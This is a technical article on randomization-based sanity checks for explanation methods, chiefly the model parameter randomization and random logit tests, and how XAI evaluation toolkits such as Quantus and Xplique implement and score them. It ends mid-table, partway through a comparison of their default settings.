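# Randomization-based metrics in explainable AI evaluation toolkits and libraries

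## What do randomization tests ask of an explanation?

Randomization tests check explanations of why a neural network gives the outputs it does. A tester changes something that a good explanation should depend on, usually the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), then computes the explanation again and measures how much it has changed. If it has barely changed, that counts against the method that produced it. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) introduced the best-known of these tests for image classifiers in 2018, and software libraries now offer such tests as ready-made metrics. The library Quantus calls the main one the model parameter randomization test, or MPRT. It also includes the random logit test, which leaves the weights alone and compares the explanation for one class with the explanation for another class chosen at random. A logit is a classifier's raw score for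 a class, before conversion to a probability.

### Attribution maps and the missing answer key

Randomization tests are mostly applied to attribution maps, which score each input feature by its importance to one output of the model. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, so the map is also an image. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) shows such a map for a photograph of a gazelle. The bright pixels are the ones where a tiny change would most affect the network's "gazelle" score. They match the animal only roughly, and the map looks noisy.

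Smilkov and colleagues could not tell whether the noisy map was a bad one. The noise might come from the method, or the network might really rely on scattered pixels. Normally there is no correct map to compare with, because nobody knows in advance which pixels a network uses.

The outline of the object is a poor substitute for a known correct map. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe an image of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where their map also highlights pixels on the leaf. The leaf may well have contributed to the network's answer, and if it did, a map confined to the butterfly would be wrong. Researchers can be confident of the correct map when they design the task so that only one object in the picture determines the label, as Yona and Greenfeld (2021) did in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

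Six methods of making attribution maps recur in this literature:

- Gradient, also called saliency. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, $M_c(x) = \partial S_c(x)/\partial x$, where $x$ is the image and $S_c$ the score for class $c$. A single backward pass through the network yields the whole map.
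- SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image. Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change beyond 50 copies.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two.
- Guided Backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), is the gradient with one alteration. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero, and at every ReLU the backward pass discards negative gradients. The pictures come out sharper.
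- Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score, sums them and keeps the positive part. The result is coarse, so Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by the Guided Backpropagation map to recover pixel detail.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts from the output score and shares it back through the layers, keeping the total constant, until the pixels hold all of it. Positive values are evidence for the class and negative values evidence against.

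Sundararajan and colleagues developed Integrated Gradients because the plain gradient can miss a feature that affects the output. They illustrate this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Moving from $x=0$ to $x=2$ raises $f$ from 0 to 1, but $f$ is flat from 1 onwards, so the gradient at $x=2$ is zero and the gradient method gives $x$ no credit. Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient along the line from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives $x$ the full credit of 1.

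### The 2018 experiments

Researchers often judged saliency methods by how convincing their maps looked, because they had no correct explanations to compare them with. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this is unsafe. Their simplest example was an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image. It uses no model or training data, so it cannot explain any classifier, yet its output closely resembles the maps from several published methods.

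They proposed two tests. In the model parameter randomization test, they replaced trained weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. The cascading version randomizes the output layer first, then the layer below as well, and so on until no trained weights remain. The other version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution led to the same findings. The main networks were Inception v3 and two much smaller ones. Inception v3 is a large image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and they randomized it in 17 blocks. The smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, were trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, its clothing counterpart.

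The data randomization test compares a network's maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training images and trained networks on them until training accuracy exceeded 95%. Such a network can only have memorized its examples, and on new images it does no better than guessing. In their medical example, if an explanation of a CT scan looks the same after the diagnoses have been assigned at random, it never explained the link between scan and diagnosis. The test requires a second training run, which the parameter test does not.

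Both tests need a similarity measure, a function that takes two maps and returns one number. The measures that matter most later are Spearman correlation and SSIM.

Spearman correlation ranks the pixels of each map by value and compares only the ranks. It is 1 when the two orders match, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The result can change greatly if the tester takes absolute values first. For example, the three-pixel maps $(0.9, 0.5, 0.1)$ and $(-0.9, 0.5, 0.1)$ have a correlation of −0.5, but taking absolute values makes them identical and raises it to 1.

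SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares images patch by patch. A small window slides over both maps, and at each position the measure combines the two local means $\mu$, the two local variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, which captures whether the maps rise and fall together inside the window:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

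The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the denominator away from zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical maps score 1. Unlike Spearman correlation, SSIM depends on which pixels are neighbours, so rearranging the pixels of both maps in the same way generally changes the SSIM but not the Spearman correlation.

Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity using Spearman correlation with and without signs, SSIM with a five-pixel window, and the correlation of local edge directions. To find out how unrelated images score on these measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure noise. The Spearman and SSIM scores were within about 0.0005 of zero.

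The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Their maps changed when the weights were randomized and also when the labels were shuffled. SmoothGrad's maps also changed with shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed nearly the same no matter how much of the network was randomized. In another trial, on a network that estimates a child's age from a hand X-ray, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually the same map for the trained network as for one with entirely random weights.

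Integrated Gradients and gradient×input, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, fell in between. On the ImageNet network, a bird was still visible in these maps after several blocks were randomized, and the Spearman correlation on absolute values reflected this. When signs were kept, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The multiplication accounts for much of this. An MNIST image is zero outside the digit, so its product with any gradient, even a random one, is also zero outside the digit. Some variants of LRP approximate the same product.

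Adebayo and colleagues did not use a numerical cut-off to reach these verdicts. In the SSIM results for Inception v3, Grad-CAM ranks at the top with the two methods that failed, but they still counted it as sensitive to the weights. The ranking is best read as a 2018 result, since later authors disputed it. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) collects objections to the preprocessing of the maps, the order of the layers and the similarity measures.

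### Necessary, but not sufficient

The argument behind the parameter test has held up better than the ranking. A trained network and a random one of the same architecture differ only in their weights, so a method that returns the same map for both isn't using anything the trained network learned. Its maps might still reflect the input image or the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues accept that such maps can be useful to someone who only wants to know about the architecture. The maps are useless for debugging a model or finding out what it learned.

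The same reasoning applies to more than pixel-based explanations. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, notes in its catalogue of evaluation metrics that the test suits any type of explanation that has a suitable similarity measure.

Passing a randomization test establishes much less. A method that ignores the network and outputs fresh random numbers every time appears ideally sensitive to the weights, because its maps before and after randomization are unrelated and their similarity is close to zero. Flipping the sign of every value in the gradient method's maps does not change the Spearman correlation or SSIM, because both maps flip together, yet all the evidence for a class now reads as evidence against it. An explanation of what a model learned must depend on the weights, but many wrong explanations also depend on them.

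Yona and Greenfeld accept that condition but suspect it is too weak to help much in choosing between methods. On the tasks they built, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. The random-number method is still useful as a control. Quantus' *User guidelines* advise running a metric on a random attribution to check that the metric behaves well in the setting at hand. A random attribution should score badly on a sound metric, but it scores well on raw similarity.

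### Toolkits and the other families of metrics

An evaluation toolkit is a software library that implements many such metrics behind a common interface. The user typically supplies a model, a batch of labeled inputs, and either the attribution maps or a function that computes them, and the toolkit returns scores. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) say they built *Quantus* because researchers kept devising their own evaluations, with different parameters and ways of normalizing the maps, and reached results that others could not easily compare. Besides randomization tests, these libraries include several other kinds of metric, three of which matter here.

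Faithfulness metrics measure whether the features an explanation ranks as important affect the model's output. Pixel Flipping, a typical one, replaces pixels, for instance with black, starting from the highest-ranked, and records the class score as it goes. If blacking out the top 5% of pixels in the gazelle photograph lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, while blacking out a random 5% barely changes it, the map has identified pixels that affect the score. Sundararajan and colleagues object that a half-blackened photograph is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. *NObSP* (2026) removes whole regions when it evaluates class activation maps, the coarse family that includes Grad-CAM, because single pixels are too fine a unit for them.

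Robustness metrics measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Max-Sensitivity adds faint noise to the photograph several times, recomputes the explanation map each time and reports the largest change. A low score is good, provided the model's output stayed roughly the same.

Complexity metrics measure how few features carry most of an explanation's importance. The Sparseness metric does this with the Gini index, which is also used to measure income inequality. A four-pixel map of $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ scores 0.75, and an even map of $(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$ scores 0. A concentrated map is easier to read, but it may highlight the wrong pixels.

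An edge detector would probably do fairly well on all three. Its output should change only a little when the image changes a little, edges fill a small share of most photographs, and blacking out the edges of an animal may well lower the classifier's score. But it fails under weight randomization, because its map doesn't depend on the classifier's weights. The maps from before and after randomization have a similarity of exactly 1 at every step.

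## Which toolkits include randomization tests?

Quantus and Xplique, two open-source Python libraries, both offer the parameter randomization test and the random logit test. Most other well-known evaluation toolkits, including OpenXAI, offer neither.

Before Quantus appeared in 2022, researchers who wanted a randomization test usually wrote their own. The 2019 paper on the attribution method PruneGrad ran the parameter test on 1,000 ImageNet images and measured similarity with Spearman correlation, with and without absolute values. The 2021 paper on InputIBA, another attribution method, used 1,000 samples and SSIM. The two results don't show which method is more sensitive to the weights, because Spearman correlations can't be converted to SSIM scores.

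### Quantus and its six categories

Hedström and colleagues described Quantus in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in January 2023. They worried that many papers on explanation methods based their conclusions on one-sided evaluations. Adding another metric to a Quantus evaluation takes about one line of code. Users can also substitute their own functions, such as one that chooses the replacement value for pixels removed by a faithfulness metric.

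The metrics fall into six categories: faithfulness, robustness, complexity, localization, axiomatic and randomization. Localization metrics measure how much of the highlighted area falls inside a region of interest, such as a box around the object. Axiomatic metrics check formal properties, such as whether the values in a map add up to the change in the model's output.

The Quantus paper lists 27 metrics in the library: nine for faithfulness, six for localization, four for robustness, three for complexity, three axiomatic ones and two randomization tests. (Elsewhere it puts the total above 30.) It compares Quantus with three other libraries, none of which had a randomization test. Captum, the explanation library for PyTorch, and IBM's AIX360 had two metrics each, and TorchRay had one. The comparison is a little lopsided because those libraries exist mainly to produce explanations, while Quantus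 exists to evaluate them.

Hedström and colleagues define the randomization category to include random changes to the model or to the data labels, but neither of the two packaged tests shuffles the labels. The data randomization test from 2018 is missing. A general-purpose library would have trouble offering it because the test requires the user's training data and training procedure as well as the finished model.

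Quantus has since added more metrics, including two revised versions of the parameter test, Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT. In *BEExAI*, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) counted 37 metrics in the library: 12 for faithfulness, 12 for robustness, three for complexity and ten others. Those ten are fewer than the 11 localization, axiomatic and randomization metrics in the earlier count, probably because the two groups sorted some metrics differently. Sithakoul and colleagues also note that some of the 37 overlap or are versions of the same metric, so the total is a poor guide to how many distinct properties Quantus can measure.

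### OpenXAI has a random baseline but no randomization test

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, presented a benchmark for tabular data, such as credit applications and medical records. It supplies eight datasets, trained models to go with them and public leaderboards. Its metrics fall into three groups:

- Faithfulness metrics include several that compare an explanation with a known correct one.
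- Stability metrics are what Quantus calls robustness metrics.
- Fairness metrics compare the other scores between groups of people, such as men and women.

No metric on OpenXAI's list randomizes a model's weights or compares the explanations for two classes. As of January 2026, the leaderboards still had no randomization column. Agarwal and colleagues give the number of metrics as 11 in some places and 22 in another. The larger figure probably counts each metric twice, once by itself and once as a fairness comparison, since some leaderboards have 11 ordinary columns and 11 fairness columns.

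Agarwal and colleagues write that OpenXAI subsumes the popular faithfulness and stability metrics in Quantus, but this claim does not extend to every metric in Quantus.

OpenXAI also has a random baseline, which gives every feature a random importance. Quantus' guidelines recommend the same kind of control. Unlike the parameter test, it randomizes the explanation and leaves the model unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues tried the baseline with a logistic regression model on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications. One of their metrics measures how much the prediction changes when the top-ranked features change, and higher is better. On this metric, gradient×input scored 0.046, only slightly better than the random baseline's 0.039, while the plain gradient scored 0.076.

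The likeliest source of confusion is a stability metric called Relative Representation Stability, or RRS. In the main text of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues describe it as the change in an explanation relative to changes in "model parameters", which sounds very much like the parameter test. The formula is different:

$$\mathrm{RRS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\lVert (e_x-e_{x'})/e_x\right\rVert_p}{\max\left(\left\lVert (L_x-L_{x'})/L_x\right\rVert_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

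Here $x'$ ranges over slightly altered copies of the input $x$ that the model still puts in the same class. The terms $e_x$ and $e_{x'}$ are the explanations of the two inputs, and $L_x$ and $L_{x'}$ are the model's internal representations of them, meaning a hidden layer's outputs. The term $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. If a little noise in the input changes the explanation by 20% and the hidden layer's output by 5%, the ratio is 4.

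The weights stay fixed throughout. The hidden layer's output changes only because the input does, and the OpenXAI leaderboards accordingly describe RRS in terms of internal representations. For logistic regression models, Agarwal and colleagues treat RRS as equivalent to Relative Output Stability, which divides by the change in the model's output instead. That is reasonable if RRS concerns internal representations rather than parameters, because a logistic regression has parameters but no hidden layer between input and output.

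RRS and the parameter test reward opposite behavior. Agarwal and colleagues count lower stability scores as better, so an explanation that never changes would get a perfect RRS of zero but fail the parameter test.

OpenXAI's lack of a randomization test matters little for logistic regression, because the toolkit takes the model's own coefficients as the correct explanation, and a method that ignored the weights could match them only by luck. On the HELOC dataset, the random baseline's ranking of features had a correlation of 0.002 with the correct ranking, while the gradient's had a correlation of 1. OpenXAI has no correct explanations for its neural networks, so it has no direct way of detecting a method that ignores their weights.

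### Coverage in other libraries

Xplique is a library from DEEL, a research project on explainable and dependable AI. In March 2026 DEEL's *API* page for the library's metrics included a ModelRandomizationMetric and a RandomLogitMetric, together with fidelity, stability and complexity metrics. (Fidelity is another name for faithfulness.)

Captum has not added randomization tests. In January 2026, its *Metrics* page had two entries, infidelity and maximum sensitivity. Infidelity is a faithfulness metric that perturbs the input and compares the output change predicted by the map with the actual change. Maximum sensitivity is a robustness metric. PnPXAI, a library that both produces and evaluates explanations, covers complexity, sensitivity and several faithfulness metrics on its *Metrics* page. AttriBench's *Index* lists eight metrics, mostly for faithfulness, and many statistical tools, including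 plots of how strongly the metrics correlate with one another.

| Toolkit | Documented randomization tests | Other metrics | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | Parameter test, random logit test | Faithfulness, robustness, localization, complexity, axiomatic | Hedström and colleagues, January 2023 |
| Xplique | Parameter test, random logit test | Fidelity, stability, complexity | DEEL, March 2026 |
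| OpenXAI | None | Faithfulness, stability, fairness | OpenXAI, January 2026 |
| Captum | None | Infidelity, maximum sensitivity | Captum, January 2026 |
| PnPXAI | None found | Complexity, sensitivity, MuFidelity, pixel flipping | PnPXAI, November 2025 |
| AttriBench | None | Deletion, insertion, IROF, infidelity, max-sensitivity, sensitivity-n, minimal subset, impact coverage | AttriBench, June 2026 |
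| BEExAI 0.0.6 | None | Six faithfulness, one robustness, two complexity | Sithakoul and colleagues, July 2024 |
| AIX360 | None | Faithfulness, monotonicity | Sithakoul and colleagues, July 2024 |
| TorchRay | None | One localization metric | Hedström and colleagues, January 2023 |

Documentation doesn't always describe accurately what a library contains. For example, the PnPXAI page introduces the sensitivity metric with a description of the complexity metric, and only the code underneath shows that the sensitivity metric measures how much a map changes under noise.

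The term "sanity checks" can also mislead, because toolkits use it for different things. DEEL uses it for the two randomization tests, following the title of the 2018 paper. In BEExAI, Sithakoul and colleagues use it for a random baseline like the one in OpenXAI. They generate random attributions within the range of values that a real method produces, then check how the metrics score them. A toolkit's sanity checks therefore don't necessarily change the model's weights.

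Few libraries include randomization tests, partly because the toolkit has to compute a new map after every change to the weights or the class. Software that only scores finished maps can't do this. DEEL divides Xplique's metrics into those that need only the finished maps and those that need the explanation method itself, and both randomization tests are in the second group.

Captum includes maximum sensitivity but not the parameter randomization test, and the obstacle is more likely to be implementation than computing time. A toolkit must find the layers of an arbitrary network and give them suitable new weights, and the details depend on the software framework and the architecture. The test takes longer to run, but probably not by enough to explain its absence. Testing Inception v3 in 17 blocks, as in the 2018 experiments, takes 18 maps per image, one for the trained network and one for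 each stage of randomization. Maximum sensitivity takes 11 by default, one for the original image and one for each of ten noisy copies.

Tests that re-initialize a model's layers of weights can't be applied to every model BEExAI supports, because it also evaluates explanations of random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which have no such layers. Sithakoul and colleagues don't discuss randomization tests when they explain their choice of metrics. They say they preferred common metrics that take little computation, and that they included few robustness metrics partly because explaining many perturbed inputs takes a lot of computation.

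### The 2023 survey of 17 toolkits

The most detailed count is in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, a survey that Le, Nauta and colleagues presented at IJCAI in 2023. They searched GitHub in December 2022, added results from a web search and a conference program, and kept the 17 toolkits that had at least one evaluation metric. Twelve of these were purely for evaluation. Le and colleagues describe their search as semi-systematic, and their list does not include Xplique.

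They found 86 metrics and sorted them by the property each one measures, using an existing list of 12 properties called Co-12. Correctness, for example, is how well an explanation reflects the model, and continuity is stability under slight changes to the input. The toolkits covered these properties very unevenly. For heatmaps on images, one of the best-served cases, the counts were:

| Property | What it concerns | Metrics |
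|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Agreement with the model's actual behavior | 19 |
| Coherence | Agreement with what people know or expect | 11 |
| Continuity | Stability under slight changes | 8 |
| Compactness | Size of the explanation | 3 |
| Consistency | Agreement between implementations | 2 |
| Contrastivity | Difference from explanations of other outcomes | 2 |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behavior it covers | 0 |

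No toolkit had a metric for the remaining five properties. Quantus covered six of the 12 properties, more than any other toolkit, while eight toolkits covered only one.

Le and colleagues found that, at the end of 2022, Quantus was the only one of the 17 toolkits with either randomization test. They put the parameter test under correctness and the random logit test under contrastivity. The other contrastivity metric for heatmaps was the model contrast score in BAM, a 2019 benchmark whose images combine objects with scenes.

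They also tested whether a metric gives the same result in different toolkits. They chose infidelity, the metric implemented in the most toolkits (four), for which lower scores are better. They computed it for one MNIST image and three explanation methods, using the original code and three of the toolkits, all on default settings.

| Implementation | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency |
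|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

All four implementations rank the methods in the same order, but a single image is weak evidence that they agree. The sizes of the differences vary widely. Saliency scores about 216 times as high as Integrated Gradients in Quantus but only about 1.3 times as high in Captum. Le and colleagues attribute this to the toolkits' different default ways of perturbing the input. They advise against comparing values across toolkits and ask researchers to report the toolkit's version and settings along with the metric's name.

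The same comparison was not possible for the parameter test, because only one of the toolkits compared had it. Xplique now has one too, so the same caution is warranted. A parameter-test score from Xplique and one from Quantus may differ because the explanation methods differ or because the software does, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

### Common names without common categories

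Toolkits have standardized the tests' names more than their classification. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), the research behind DFKI's catalogue, reviews 362 publications that propose or modify evaluation metrics and merges the metrics into 41 groups. One group is called Model Parameter Randomization Test, as in Quantus, and another is called Data Randomization Test. No group is named after the random logit test, and the closest name is Output Contrastivity.

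Dembinsky and colleagues classify 41 groups of metrics partly by how much they interfere with the model and its data. Twenty-six groups need no interference, seven alter the input, and six alter the model, including both randomization groups. The remaining two require special data or models with a known correct explanation. The parameter test has five references in their review and the data test has two, compared with 119 for evaluation on datasets with known correct explanations. The references are to papers that propose a metric or a variant of it, so the counts don't measure how often researchers use the tests, but they do suggest that few people have tried to redesign them.

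Hedström and colleagues group the two Quantus tests together because both randomize something, while Le and colleagues separate them because one concerns correctness and the other contrastivity. Le and colleagues' table lists only the parameter test under "randomization".

Dembinsky and colleagues also list 30 earlier reviews and the properties each uses to classify metrics. Randomization is a category in only two of them, the Quantus paper and Bommer and colleagues' 2024 evaluation of explanation methods in climate science. The latter uses five of Quantus' six categories. Faithfulness or fidelity appears far more often.

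Toolkits can also differ on whether high or low scores are good. Hedström and colleagues treat higher scores as better in the randomization category because they are considering how much an explanation deteriorates, though they warn that individual metrics may be exceptions. DEEL tells Xplique users that lower similarity scores are better. Both describe the same desirable result, but a table of scores without explanation could easily confuse a reader who knows only one of the libraries.

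A later review, *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025), uses all six Quantus categories to sort studies of attention-based models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and text. It covers studies published between January 2020 and January 2024, and lists 18 papers under faithfulness, five under localization, two under complexity and one under robustness. It found none that used a randomization or axiomatic metric. The largest group, with 47 entries, consists of qualitative judgments, such as whether an explanation looks plausible to the authors or to an expert.

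One explanation offered for the absence of randomization metrics is that the tests are difficult to set up. A tester has to decide what to randomize and how quickly, and find a measure of deterioration that works for every kind of input. In a model of images and text, for example, a tester could randomize the part that processes the image, the part that processes the words or the layers that combine them, and the explanation may combine a pixel map with word scores. This explanation seems fair, but timing must also have contributed. Many of these papers appeared before Quantus or soon after it, and early versions of Quantus concentrated on attribution maps for image classifiers.

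## How does a toolkit turn parameter randomization into a score?

Quantus and Xplique automate much of the setup for the parameter randomization test. They differ in how much of the model they randomize and how many numbers they return, so they can give the same explanation method very different scores.

### The steps

For a single image, the full version of the test works like this:

1. Compute the attribution map for one class with the trained model.
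2. Copy the model, so that the trained weights survive the test.
3. Re-initialize one layer of the copy, replacing its trained weights with random ones.
4. Compute the map for the same image and the same class with the altered copy.
5. Put both maps on a common scale, if the settings call for it.
6. Compare the maps with a similarity measure and record the result.
7. Re-initialize another layer and repeat steps 4 to 6, until every layer has had its turn.

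The toolkit repeats this for each image in the batch, and the user or the toolkit then averages over the images. Hedström and colleagues write each comparison as

$$q=\rho(e,\hat{e}_l)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $e=\Phi(f,x,y)$ is the original map. Here $f$ is the trained model, $x$ the input, $y$ the class to explain and $\Phi$ the explanation method with its settings.
- $l$ is the layer that the randomization has reached. In a model with $L$ layers, $l$ runs from $L$ down to 1 if the test starts at the output.
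- $\hat{e}_l=\Phi(\hat{f}_l,x,y)$ is the new map, where $\hat{f}_l$ is the copy of the model at that stage.
- $\rho$ is the similarity measure.
- $q$ is the score for that stage. For a method that depends on the weights, it should be far below 1.

The explained class $y$ stays the same throughout, even though a randomized network will probably predict a different one. If the code explained the newly predicted class instead, the map could change just because the class had changed. The score would then mix the parameter test with something closer to the random logit test.

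The explanation method's settings also stay the same, but some methods are themselves random. SmoothGrad adds fresh noise to the image each time, so two of its maps differ slightly even when the model hasn't changed. A tester can measure this difference by running the method twice on the trained model. If the two maps have a similarity of 0.95, the tester should compare later scores with 0.95 rather than 1.

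Storing a separate copy of a large model for every stage can use up the computer's memory, and Quantus' documentation mentions such failures. The library therefore uses a generator, a function that produces the altered models one at a time.

### Which layers to randomize

Quantus can randomize layers in three orders. Top-down order starts at the output layer and adds the next layer below at each step, as in the 2018 cascading test. Bottom-up order starts at the input and adds the next layer above. Independent order randomizes one layer at a time while the others keep their trained weights. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (Sriram and Conati, 2023) describes independent order for convolutional networks, with SSIM and rank correlation as the similarity measures. DFKI's catalogue also lists a version that randomizes the whole network at once.

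The meaning of the final score in a series depends on the randomization order. Top-down and bottom-up runs both end with a fully randomized model, so their final scores should be about the same, even if their earlier scores differ. An independent run randomizes only one layer at a time, so its final score reflects only the last layer on the list and isn't comparable to the final score of a top-down run.

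By default, Xplique's *Model Randomization Metric* randomizes the 25% of layers nearest the output and then compares maps once, rather than after every layer, according to its documentation page. Users can choose another fraction, name a layer to stop at, or start from the input side. To get a full curve, they would have to run the metric several times with different stopping points.

A quarter of a network's layers may hold much more or less than a quarter of its weights. VGG-16, an image classifier that researchers often use in these tests, has 16 layers with weights. The four nearest the output hold about 91% of the weights because they include the very large fully connected layers. Randomizing those four replaces most of the network's learned weights, but the 12 convolutional layers below them still extract the same visual features.

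A toolkit also needs a rule for what counts as a layer. Pooling layers and ReLUs have no weights to randomize. Batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers, have trained values, but they normally start training with every scale at 1 and every shift at 0. Resetting such a layer to its starting state therefore erases its trained values but doesn't randomize it.

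These decisions can greatly change the length of the curve. ResNet-18, the network in one of Quantus' tutorials, has 20 convolutional layers, 20 batch normalization layers and one fully connected layer. (The 18 in its name leaves out the batch normalization layers and three convolutions on shortcut connections.) The curve has 41 steps if the software randomizes each of these layers separately, or 21 if it skips batch normalization. Adebayo and colleagues avoided a long curve for Inception v3 by grouping its layers into blocks.

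The number of steps also largely determines the amount of computation. A 41-step curve requires 42 maps for each image, including the original map, while Xplique's default requires only two.

### The new weights and the random seed

Adebayo and colleagues drew new weights from a distribution, but a tester can also shuffle the existing ones. Binder (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep*, describes the test as a random permutation of the parameters in one or more layers. Taken literally, this keeps a layer's values and only changes their positions, so weights of 0.8, −0.1 and 0.02 might become 0.02, 0.8 and −0.1.

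Shuffling preserves the average and spread of a layer's weights, while newly drawn weights can be much larger or smaller than the trained ones, which can affect the size of the values in the new map. If those values all shrink by the same factor, the pixels keep their ranking, so Spearman correlation stays the same. A plain distance between the maps would change unless the code normalizes them first.

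Neither Quantus' generator nor Xplique's metric has an argument for the distribution of the new weights. Xplique lets users choose a randomization strategy, though, so they could presumably write one that draws the weights from a different distribution.

Quantus and Xplique both seed their random number generators with 42 by default, so a run is repeatable with the same software and settings. The two libraries may generate random weights differently, so the same seed may not give them the same weights.

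A score from one seed also reflects only one random draw. A method that scores 0.10 with seed 42 might score 0.15 with another seed, in which case a difference of 0.05 between two methods would mean little. Repeating the test with several seeds would show how much the score varies. The tester can reuse the original model's maps but must recompute the randomized models' maps for each seed.

### From two maps to one number

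The code may take absolute values before comparing the maps, so that evidence for a class and evidence against it look the same. This can happen in the metric or earlier, when the explanation method computes the map. An example in a copy of Quantus' README on the software index Ecosyste.ms takes absolute values when it computes saliency maps but keeps the signs for Integrated Gradients. Turning off absolute values in the metric would not restore the signs in those saliency maps.

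Normalization rescales the values in each map. According to Hedström and colleagues, the original implementation of the test used the minimum and maximum:

$$e'=\frac{e-\min(e)}{\max(e)-\min(e)}$$

One extreme pixel can dominate this calculation. A map of $(0, 1, 2, 100)$ becomes $(0, 0.01, 0.02, 1)$, so the differences among the first three pixels almost disappear. Another method divides every value by the square root of the map's average squared value. For the map $(3, -4, 0, 0)$, the average square is 6.25 and its root is 2.5, so the result is $(1.2, -1.6, 0, 0)$. This method keeps zero at zero and depends less on a single pixel.

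Neither kind of normalization affects Spearman correlation, since both leave the pixels in the same order. For SSIM and for distances, normalization does matter.

Quantus offers many functions for the comparison, including Spearman, Pearson and Kendall correlation, cosine similarity, SSIM and several distances. The library calls them all similarity functions, but a higher value doesn't always mean more similar maps. Two identical maps have a Spearman correlation of 1 but a Euclidean distance of 0. High scores are therefore better when the parameter test uses Euclidean distance.

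Some maps can't be compared by correlation. Grad-CAM keeps only positive values, so a randomized network might produce a map that is zero everywhere. All pixels in such a map have the same rank, so its Spearman correlation with any other map is undefined. The software could drop the image, count the correlation as zero or return an error value. If many images are affected, this choice could noticeably change the average.

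### One experiment, three scores

Suppose a tester randomizes a four-layer model from the top down, and the similarity to the original map is 0.9 after the first step, then 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. There are at least three reasonable ways to report this as a single score:

- The last value is 0.1. It compares the trained model with a fully randomized one.
- The average over the four steps is $(0.9+0.7+0.4+0.1)/4=0.525$. It rewards methods whose maps change early.
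- The value after the top quarter of the layers is 0.9. This corresponds to Xplique's default, which would randomize one layer of the four.

Readers might conclude that the method is largely insensitive to the weights if they saw only the 0.9, and the opposite if they saw only the 0.1.

The choice can also change which of two methods looks better. A second method whose similarity is 0.5 after every step would score worse than the first on the last value (0.5 against 0.1), but slightly better on the average and much better after the top quarter.

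Hedström and colleagues also summarize curves by the area under them, and lower is again better. If the curve starts at 1 for the unaltered model and each step is one quarter wide, joining the points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.64. This is higher than the average of 0.525 mainly because the area includes the starting point.

The average also depends on how the software counts layers. If it treated a batch normalization layer as a fifth step and the similarity stayed at 0.7 there, the average would rise from 0.525 to 0.56, while the last value would still be 0.1.

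Averaging over images can hide even more, because Spearman correlations can be negative. An average of 0.1 could mean a correlation of 0.1 on every image, or 0.6 on half of them and −0.4 on the other half. In an extreme case, a method might always highlight the same edges, and the weights might determine only whether those edges count for or against the class. After randomization, some maps would match the originals perfectly and others would be their exact opposites. The average could be close to zero, which looks like a pass, even though randomization didn't change which edges the method highlights.

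"Lower is better" can mislead when scores are negative. Xplique's score has a stated range of −1 to 1. Testers who take its advice to prefer lower values literally would rate −1, a complete reversal of the ranking, as better than 0, the score expected of unrelated maps. They can catch this by looking at scores for individual images or by also computing the correlation on absolute values.

### Settings in Quantus and Xplique

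The first column of the table lists the defaults of Quantus' layer generator, which supplies the randomized models. The second lists the values that a Quantus tutorial sets explicitly to run the whole metric on ResNet-18. The tutorial's notebook has a log entry from December 2022. The third column lists Xplique's defaults.

| Setting | Quantus layer generator, default | Quantus tutorial, explicit | Xplique, default |
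|---|---|---|---|
| Layer order | Top-down | Bottom-up | Top-down |
| Extent | One more layer at each step | One more layer at each step | 25% of layers, nearest the output |
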